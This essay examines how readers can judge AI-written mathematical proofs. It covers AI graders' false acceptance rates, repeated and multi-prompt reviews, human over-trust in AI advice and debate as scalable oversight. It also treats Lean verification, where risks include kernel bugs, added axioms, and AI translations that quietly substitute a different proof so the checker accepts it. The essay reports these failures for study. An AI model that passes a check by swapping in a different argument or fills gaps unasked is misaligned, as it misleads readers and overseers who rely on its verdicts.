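In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) withdrew one of their own objections because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar from a formula. In the manuscript, the bar changes the symbol for winning to mean *losing*. If the average chance of losing is above δ, at least one remaining game has a chance of losing above δ. Adding that game multiplies the chance of winning them all by less than 1 − δ, as the argument needs. Anyone who copies a proof from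 a PDF into a chatbot could run into the same problem.

AI graders raise false alarms as well. In the study of Euclid's *Elements*, an AI judge flagged 29 errors in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, and Li and colleagues report that experts rejected three of them. The judge had compared the AI proofs with Heath's longer proof, which includes a case about cubes, and counted the missing case as an error even though the theorem didn't require it.

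### What a careful non-expert could catch

The counts in the table come from students reading short human-written arguments. The other two columns are inferences about AI proofs, drawn from the cases above.

| Error | Students who failed to reject it | Check open to a non-expert | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | No comparable count | Put numbers into both sides of a step | Formulae that the reader can't evaluate |
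| Missing case or flawed structure | 11 of 18 (converse), 7 of 16 (existence) | Write down how the proof should open and close, and list the cases | A case that only specialists know about |
| False general claim | 8 of 18 (primes), 7 of 13 (square roots) | Try simple and extreme examples | Counterexamples among unfamiliar objects |
| Wrong or invented citation | No count | Find the source and compare its wording | Whether the theorem's conditions hold |
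| Changed problem | No count | Compare the result with the question word by word | A change hidden in a technical term |

Non-experts are probably most likely to catch an invented source, a few examples offered as a proof, or a slip in school-level algebra, because finding these takes more patience than knowledge. Structural errors also take little specialist knowledge to find, but the student results suggest that many readers will miss them unless prompted to look. An interviewer's questions helped Selden and Selden's students, but prompting isn't always enough, since seven of Vroom and Alzaga Elizondo's 16 students still accepted the flawed existence argument.

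Non-experts are least likely to catch a theorem used outside its conditions or a false claim about objects they have never worked with. They may still be able to reject such a proof by finding a simpler mistake in it, because one serious error is enough. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 24 errors that referees found in 13 flawed First Proof solutions. But finding no mistakes is not enough to accept a proof. A reader could run every check in the table on an answer to Weinberger's question, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the lemma about Lefschetz numbers was true.

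## Whether AI reviewers make a non-expert's verdict reliable

A reader who can't check a proof can get help from an AI grader, a language model that scores proofs or lists suspected errors in them. The reader then decides whether to accept the proof. The grader may miss errors or report ones that aren't there, and the reader may trust it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Researchers have measured graders' mistakes by comparing the graders' verdicts on AI-written proofs with those of experts. The evidence on how people use AI advice is less direct, because the experiments below asked paid online workers about law, medicine and an invented language, not mathematics.

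### How often graders accept flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as graders of university mathematics proofs. Five AI systems wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring them from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The most lenient grader, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, so about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

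DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but it still misjudged about a fifth of the proofs. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones, which makes about 13 wrong acceptances and 8 wrong rejections in every 100 proofs. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

The AI graders' bias changes with the subject, so readers can't correct for it by lowering every score slightly. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think the graders were penalizing complex analysis proofs for omitting routine steps that experts are happy to leave unstated.

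*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models grade 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts had labelled each proof valid or invalid and located the errors. The paper's main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on valid proofs (*a*) and on invalid ones (*b*), or 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). It is low if either accuracy is low, so a grader that accepts every proof scores zero, even though the ordinary average of its two accuracies is 50%.

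Kong and colleagues scored each grader on its verdicts alone, then again requiring its reasons to agree with the experts' analysis. The best score under the stricter rule was 65.1.

| Grader | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
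| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

These rates are probably worse than they would be on typical proofs, because the researchers chose proofs on which another AI model had given inconsistent verdicts. The models tested also date from the middle of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since come out.

The stricter score matters to a reader who wants to check the grader's reasons. Out of 100 invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected about 73, but for 18 of those its explanation didn't agree with the experts'. A reader who overruled the grader whenever its explanation was wrong could accept as many as 45 of the 100 invalid proofs, while one who followed the grader's verdicts would accept 27. Checking the explanations can also help a reader recognize valid proofs that the grader rejected, but a proof may still be invalid when the grader's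 objection to it is wrong.

Kong and colleagues found that 74 of the 112 invalid proofs GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning, such as circular arguments, false claims or unjustified leaps, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. Students often miss errors like these too, so GPT-5.5 may not catch the errors a non-expert reader misses. However, the counts don't show which errors are hardest for GPT-5.5 to catch, because they don't account for how common each type was among all the invalid proofs.

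A model that is good at proving theorems isn't necessarily a good grader. On 31 doctoral-exam problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21), because strong provers also tended to reject more valid proofs.

### Polish, and the missing answer key

Some AI graders respond to the same surface features that people do. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulae. The correlations were small (0.17 and 0.16), so LaTeX density accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't show this tendency.

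Polish can also mislead even an AI grader that has a reference solution and a marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofGrader, which gives both to OpenAI's o3, has it score competition proofs from 0 to 7, and takes the median of five runs. On 435 AI-written proofs, its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. The researchers then read 50 solutions for which at least two of the runs had been off by two points or more. ProofGrader had given too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, even when their central claims were false. It had also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification.

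A reader impressed by an elaborate proof may therefore get a second opinion from a grader that also scores proofs higher for being elaborate.

Most readers of a new proof have no reference solution to give an AI grader. When Ma and colleagues removed both the solution and the marking scheme, o3 overrated the weakest proofs, which experts had scored 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. The graders in Gonzalez and colleagues' study had marking schemes that experts had refined for each problem, so even GPT-5.2 Pro, with its 38% false acceptance rate, had expert help.

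Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how graders miss errors in Olympiad-level proofs. In one common failure, the grader repeats the flawed reasoning and agrees with it. In another, it finds a gap, makes up an argument to fill it and then accepts the proof as though the author had supplied that argument. A written review can therefore contain a good argument for a step that the proof never justified.

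The prompt also affects an AI reviewer's accuracy. One strict prompt, with instructions to evaluate the proof step by step, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs. A non-expert who gets different verdicts from two prompts can't tell from the verdicts alone which prompt suits the proof.

### Asking the same model eight times

An AI grader's verdict can change from one run to the next, so a natural precaution is to run it several times. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI answers to 300 university textbook problems, about three-quarters of which asked for a proof. A single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was given the reference solution and reviewed each answer eight times. Experts who couldn't see its verdicts then graded 600 of the answers, 150 from each row of this table.

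| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Experts found a substantive error in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% |

Answers with more clean reviews were much less likely to contain an error, but about one in 13 answers with eight clean reviews still had one. The experts' grades were also imperfect, since two experts who graded the same answers agreed 89% of the time.

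If the eight reviews had been independent, errors should almost never have survived all of them. The table implies that about half of the answers were flawed and that a single review missed between 14% and 31% of the flawed ones. The range is wide because the third row combines answers with anywhere from one to six clean reviews. Even at a 31% miss rate, eight independent reviews would all miss about one flawed answer in 11,000, but these eight all missed about one in 16.

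Repeating a review with the same model has limited benefit because some errors are hard for the model on every run. As an invented example, suppose a model reviews 100 flawed proofs. In 90 of them it catches the error nine times out of ten, but the error in the other 10 depends on a fact missing from its training. One review will miss about 19 of the 100. Eight reviews will catch virtually all of the 90 but still miss the other 10, because running the model again doesn't supply the missing fact. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports the same pattern in a different test, where extra votes by one model caught more wrong proofs at first, but then the gains levelled off.

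More reviews also give the grader more chances to object to a correct proof. Fang and colleagues rejected an answer if any of the eight reviews reported an error. Going by the table, that rule accepted about 6% of the flawed answers and rejected about 21% of the correct ones.

Running an AI grader several times with different instructions can catch errors that repeating the same instructions misses. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to develop 12 prompts, each telling the grader to check a proof in a different way. With all 12, a small open model found 137 of the 140 errors in the proofs used to develop the prompts, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. Some prompts were too harsh to use alone, rejecting as many as 37% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set of 12 runs and accepted a proof if at least 8 runs approved it. This raised the accuracy of small models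 by up to 9.1 percentage points, enough in some cases to match much larger models. A non-expert could use a set of prompts like this without understanding the proof, but would still depend on the mathematical knowledge in the underlying model.

### Searching for errors, then testing each one

*One-Sided Verification* introduces OSVerify, a checking system that separates finding possible errors from judging them. One AI agent repeatedly divides the proof into smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. Another considers each item on the list separately and classifies it as not an error, a minor error or a substantial error. The system rejects the proof if it confirms even one substantial error.

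This design relies on specific objections being easier to judge than whole proofs. The researchers tested this with one AI model on solutions to First Proof's research problems. The model scored a randomly chosen correct proof higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time, and a fatal objection higher than a harmless or mistaken one 90% of the time.

The researchers then compared OSVerify with ordinary voting, with both set to reject no more than 5% of the correct proofs. On the research problems, voting caught 36% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify caught 58%, or 62% after extra training for the second agent. Still, about four in ten of the wrong proofs got past OSVerify and would have gone to a person as possibly correct. The researchers deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, and the set contained only 59 wrong proofs and 35 correct ones.

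With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviewers missed. According to Liu, it found the mistakes in the eleven OpenAI preprints, which covered subjects such as unit distances and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem.

In another case, twelve rounds of checks using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, then found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In a third case, three reviews by ChatGPT and its coding counterpart Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify found an error that invalidated the proof.

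This case shows that models from different companies can all miss the same error, even though twelve clean reviews from three leading models would reassure most non-experts. It also shows that how a system searches can matter more than which model it uses. But these are success stories chosen by someone who worked on OSVerify and also co-wrote the Manin proof. They don't show how often the tool accepts a flawed proof or how many of its objections were mistaken.

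The main conclusions of the eleven preprints held despite their nontrivial mistakes, so a non-expert who heard about a mistake and decided that the theorem was false would have been wrong each time. The reader also needed to know whether the mistake could be repaired, which usually takes more knowledge than confirming that it exists.

Some objections are easy for a person to confirm. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes turned out to be real. Castillo-Ramirez notes that a mathematician can confirm an AI's explanation of why a lemma fails for n = 2 in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The papers were in Castillo-Ramirez's own areas of interest, so a non-expert might have needed much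 longer to confirm some of the mistakes, or been unable to.

Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. A reader has the same problem whenever a grader reports no errors, because there is no objection to test. A reader who only examines objections will therefore accept every flawed proof that the grader passes.

### How people use advice from an AI that is usually right

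Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to decide whether to believe an AI about subjects they didn't know. In the first of two experiments, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, talked to an early ChatGPT model (GPT-3.5) and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of every four.

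Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Half of them had read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but participants who had read them did better on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

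The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, which might have helped them find errors.

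The list of suggested questions didn't make participants more accurate. Those who had it got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Expert reviewers thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out that better guidance would have worked.

More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened to participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the reason, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who confirms a few of the AI's minor claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even though those claims don't settle the question.

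Bias may be only part of the explanation. A person who knows that an AI is right three times out of four has a good reason to favor its answer, and some of the sources participants found may have been misleading. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't show that the AI's answers kept the others from scoring higher.

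Similarly, a reader with an AI-graded proof knows that the grader is often right, sees its verdict and then looks for a reason to agree or disagree. If the verdict is "no errors found", the reader could easily check a few simple calculations, find them correct and become more confident in a proof whose flaw is elsewhere.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The participants chose between two short answers, whereas someone validating a proof has to judge every step. Participants could look up a Lojban word or a rule of evidence, but a step in a new proof may not appear in any source. But a reader can sometimes refute a mathematical claim with a single example, which is rarely possible in law or medicine. The AI models were also much weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people are more tempted to defer to them, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to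 spot.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. They think people may have answered the experiment's factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy works only for people who know things that the model doesn't, and a non-expert reading a research proof may know very little that would help.

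### Debate as an aid

The two-sided arguments in the first experiment were a simple version of debate, a method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped judges more than advice from a single AI. But the single AI in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. It is harder for debate to improve on advice from an AI that is usually right. In 2025, the researchers knew of no published experiment in which a scalable oversight method had helped human judges more than seeing a leading model's answer and its argument for it.

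A debate about a proof could follow the way Selden and Selden say mathematicians resolve disagreements. One AI system would object to a step, the other would expand it, and they would continue until the dispute came down to something small enough for the reader to check. Almost anyone could judge whether 9 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. But if the debate ended with whether a theorem about infinite spaces applies, a non-expert would be choosing between two confident explanations.

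Seeing arguments on both sides might still help readers accept fewer wrong proofs, since it seemed to help when the AI's first answer was wrong. A useful test would compare readers who see a debate about a proof with readers who adopt the grader's verdict. If the first group isn't more accurate, the debate adds work without improving the decision.

### Objections that neither side can settle

Many disputes will be about whether a gap in the proof matters. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a normal omission or choice of notation as a serious error. A non-expert can see that a step is missing but may not know whether a specialist would accept the omission.

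A reader faced with an AI grader's objection should first check that the grader has read the proof correctly, since a missing symbol in text copied from a PDF can produce a false objection. They can then ask the grader for the simplest specific case in which the disputed step fails, and test it. If the step does fail in that case, it is wrong, although the theorem may still be true. If the grader can't find such a case, the step may still be wrong, because the grader may have missed one.

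Asking the AI grader to repair the proof can also help. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts told the grader to fix the proof and to reject it if the fix was more than trivial, which used the grader's tendency to fill gaps to find them. A non-expert could ask the grader to list everything it had to add. A long list suggests that the proof is incomplete as written. But the additions are also AI-written mathematics, and the reader may be no better able to check them than the original proof.

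If the objection is still unsettled, more reviews may not settle it. In Fang and colleagues' study, when one review out of eight reported an error, experts found a substantive error in 30% of the answers. That is too many to ignore the objection, but rejecting every such answer would mean rejecting more correct answers than wrong ones. The reader's best verdict is then "unsure". They can still use the theorem provisionally, as long as they say which disputed step it depends on. They can also send that step to a specialist, who may settle it much faster than they could check the whole proof.

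## What a reader must still check when a computer has verified the proof

When the Lean software accepts a proof, the reader no longer has to check whether each step is valid, but still has other things to check. Nobody seems to have tested how well non-experts do this, so the evidence comes from mathematicians' and developers' accounts of particular proofs, and from computer checks that other people have repeated.

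### How Lean checks a proof

A proved rule in Lean works like a function in a computer program. The rule "if n² is even, then n is even" takes a proof that a number's square is even and returns a proof that the number is even. If an author gives it a proof of something else, Lean rejects the step. A Lean version of Proof (d), the student argument that proved the converse, would fail at line 2, because the author has not yet proved that n is a multiple of 3.

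A person or an AI model writes the proof as code full of shortcuts, which a large program expands into basic steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step against fixed logical rules. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. Bugs in the large program matter little, because the kernel should reject any bad proof that results. Most authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library that *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

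The kernel is more dependable than the human readers and AI graders in the earlier studies, if only because length, layout and confident wording don't affect whether it accepts a proof. Even specialists can fail to verify a long proof fully. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees worked for four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales, one of the proof's two authors, then started a project to check it by computer, which took about 20 work-years.

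The kernel is software, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always eventually leads to 1. Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

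The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. That version had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had already fixed. Checking with a second kernel is therefore a good precaution, but only if both kernels are up to date.

Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Under close supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. A false proof would probably need two separate flaws to get past both versions.

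### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In February 2026, Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI system wrote the code without supervision from a Lean expert. The code might add extra axioms or tamper with how Lean processes the file. The formal statement might also contain a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. Tao considered such an error a particular risk when AI wrote the statement as well.

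Fermat's Last Theorem says that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a Lean "disproof" of it:

```
theorem fermat_is_false :
  ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The second line is the statement that there exist natural numbers a, b, c and n such that n is at least 3 and the equation holds. The third line proves it by setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3. The proof is correct because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But the statement omits the condition that a, b and c must be positive, so it is true and does not contradict Fermat's Last Theorem. The name "fermat_is_false" is only a label, and Lean does not check whether it fits the statement.

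This example reverses one from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's version says that *no* natural numbers satisfy the equation, again without requiring them to be positive. Zero makes that statement false, so nobody can prove it, and the failure exposes the mistake. Whether a missing condition is dangerous thus depends on the kind of claim. Leaving out a condition makes a claim about all numbers harder to prove, or false, but it makes a claim that some number exists easier to prove. For claims about all numbers, the danger is an extra condition, which can make the claim true only because no number meets it. For example, any claim about every even prime above 2 is true, because there are no such primes.

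The first wording of Erdős problem 728 had a gap of this kind. The problem was, roughly, to determine whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Both a and b had to be at least some small fixed fraction of n, and a + b had to exceed n by more than a certain multiple of the logarithm of n. But the wording allowed a and b to both equal n, which makes the two products the same, so one divides the other. In that case a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than required once n is large. A later wording rules this out by keeping a and b below n multiplied by a fixed number less than 1. Because the fault was in the English wording, a faithful translation into Lean would have kept it.

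Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38, or 13%, of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

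The description of a result can also claim more than the formal statement. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code establishes only "weak existence", and that the official problem description excludes this unless other properties come with it. The post disputes what OpenAI called the theorem but identifies no invalid step in the proof.

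### Definitions and axioms

Even a short formal statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the definitions that matter for the statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

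Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof does help rule out many mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem's list would probably be missing a real one, which would make the theorem false and unprovable. But a proof wouldn't catch every mistake. If the definition of "simple group" were too narrow, there would be fewer groups to classify, and the theorem could still be true.

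Extra axioms are easier to spot. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a file can add new ones. A file that adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" the hypothesis in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem relies on. Mathlib needs only three, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A non-expert can compare the list with those three names without knowing what they mean. The theorem also shouldn't depend on `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

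Tampering is the harder problem, because code that interferes with Lean could also interfere with the report. Checkers therefore export the proof to a plain file that can't run code, then give the file to separate kernels.

### Seventeen million lines and one sentence

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as a four-page note and a set of Lean files, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The files contain about 17 million lines, and there was no readable proof to examine, so trust in the proof depended on the kernel and the formal statement.

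The statement was already in Mathlib and takes only a sentence. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader of formal statements has to know, for example, why there is an exception for 1. The ordinary zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at all of them.

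This sentence comes from work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge didn't write it, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude proved. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. That proof would probably have failed if the function had been badly defined.

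The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that several kernels, including con-leche and its Rust translation, con-ron, accepted an exported copy of the proof.

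Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of further checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, he rebuilt the proof on a machine with no network connection and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes. The five main theorems, which include generalized versions of the hypothesis, used only the three standard axioms. Con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes and nanoda in about 28, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements mathematically equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This helps check the wording, because a statement that was true for a trivial reason would be unlikely to lead to them.

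The comparison tools could show only that Alpöge had proved the statement in Mathlib. People had to read that statement to judge whether it matches what Riemann meant. Non-experts can't do this without knowing what the zeta function is, and most can't run the other checks either. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

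Non-experts still rely on experts, but only to check the theorem's formal statement, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Many specialists can read one sentence and the definitions it uses, and any of them could have announced a mistake. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this approach as a form of scalable oversight, in which software checks the proof and people check the statement. It works best for famous problems that can be stated briefly using a well-used library. Few people may ever read the formal statement of an obscure theorem, especially if an AI model has only just written its definitions.

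### The written proof may be a different proof

Readers can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge's note includes an account of the parts that Claude worked out, based on a machine-written summary, but Alpöge warns that this account "might make zero sense". Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that mathematicians have compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter code may help people write a better explanation.

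Many other AI proofs come as a readable paper with Lean code attached, but the code may not show that the paper's proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why. It compares written proofs with the Lean versions that AI systems made from them, in two small examples and in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

In the first small example, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original proof would have been misled. In the second example, the original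 proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version. One written lemma bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean version uses five, so its result is weaker. In the other mismatch, the Lean bound on the effect of pressure depends on a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't use, and the argument for it is also different. GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in a little over three minutes, although the researchers' prompts had told it where to look.

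The two mismatches come from one long paper, not a random sample of proofs, so they don't give an error rate. The researchers also don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In the four-derivative lemma, the infinite sum that the paper relies on does converge, so the stronger bound may well be correct, but Lean didn't check it. The final theorem isn't affected, because the Lean proof derives it in a different way.

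The mismatches follow from how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that process rewards it for following the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by changing it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it gives little indication of how often translation fails on ordinary ones.

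How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof and disregard the paper. A student who wants to learn the argument, or a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma, also needs the written steps to be right. To check a lemma, either reader can look for its statement in the Lean code. In the Navier–Stokes case, they would find a verified bound with five derivatives, but would have to prove the bound with four themselves or ask someone who can.

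## When expert checking is needed and how reliable it is

A reader who misses half the errors can still give a useful verdict on some proofs, while even a specialist's approval of others leaves real doubt. A short formula explains the difference. Applying it to experts requires knowing how often they misjudge proofs. The evidence comes from mathematicians who read short human-written arguments and specialists who graded AI-written research proofs.

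### What an acceptance is worth

Let p be the base rate, a the share of correct proofs that a reader accepts, and f the reader's false acceptance rate. Of all the proofs the reader sees, a share pa are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. So

P(correct given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a non-expert accepts 80% of correct proofs and 50% of wrong ones, while an expert accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all the proofs they check are correct, a proof that the non-expert accepts has about a 62% chance of being correct, compared with about 95% for one that the expert accepts. If 90% of the proofs are correct, the non-expert's acceptance raises the chance only from 90% to about 94%.

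The table adds measured rates for students and for GPT-5.5. The students' rates come from Inglis and Alcock and are based on one valid argument and three flawed ones. GPT-5.5's rates come from a test by Kong and colleagues, which used proofs that were unusually hard to judge.

| Who accepted the proof | a / f | If 20% of proofs are correct | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 1.2 | 23% | 54% | 91% |
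| Imaginary non-expert | 1.6 | 29% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 42% | 75% | 96% |
| Imaginary expert | 18 | 82% | 95% | 99% |

The ratio a / f measures how much a reader's acceptance of a proof changes the odds that it is correct. The odds after acceptance equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a / f, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

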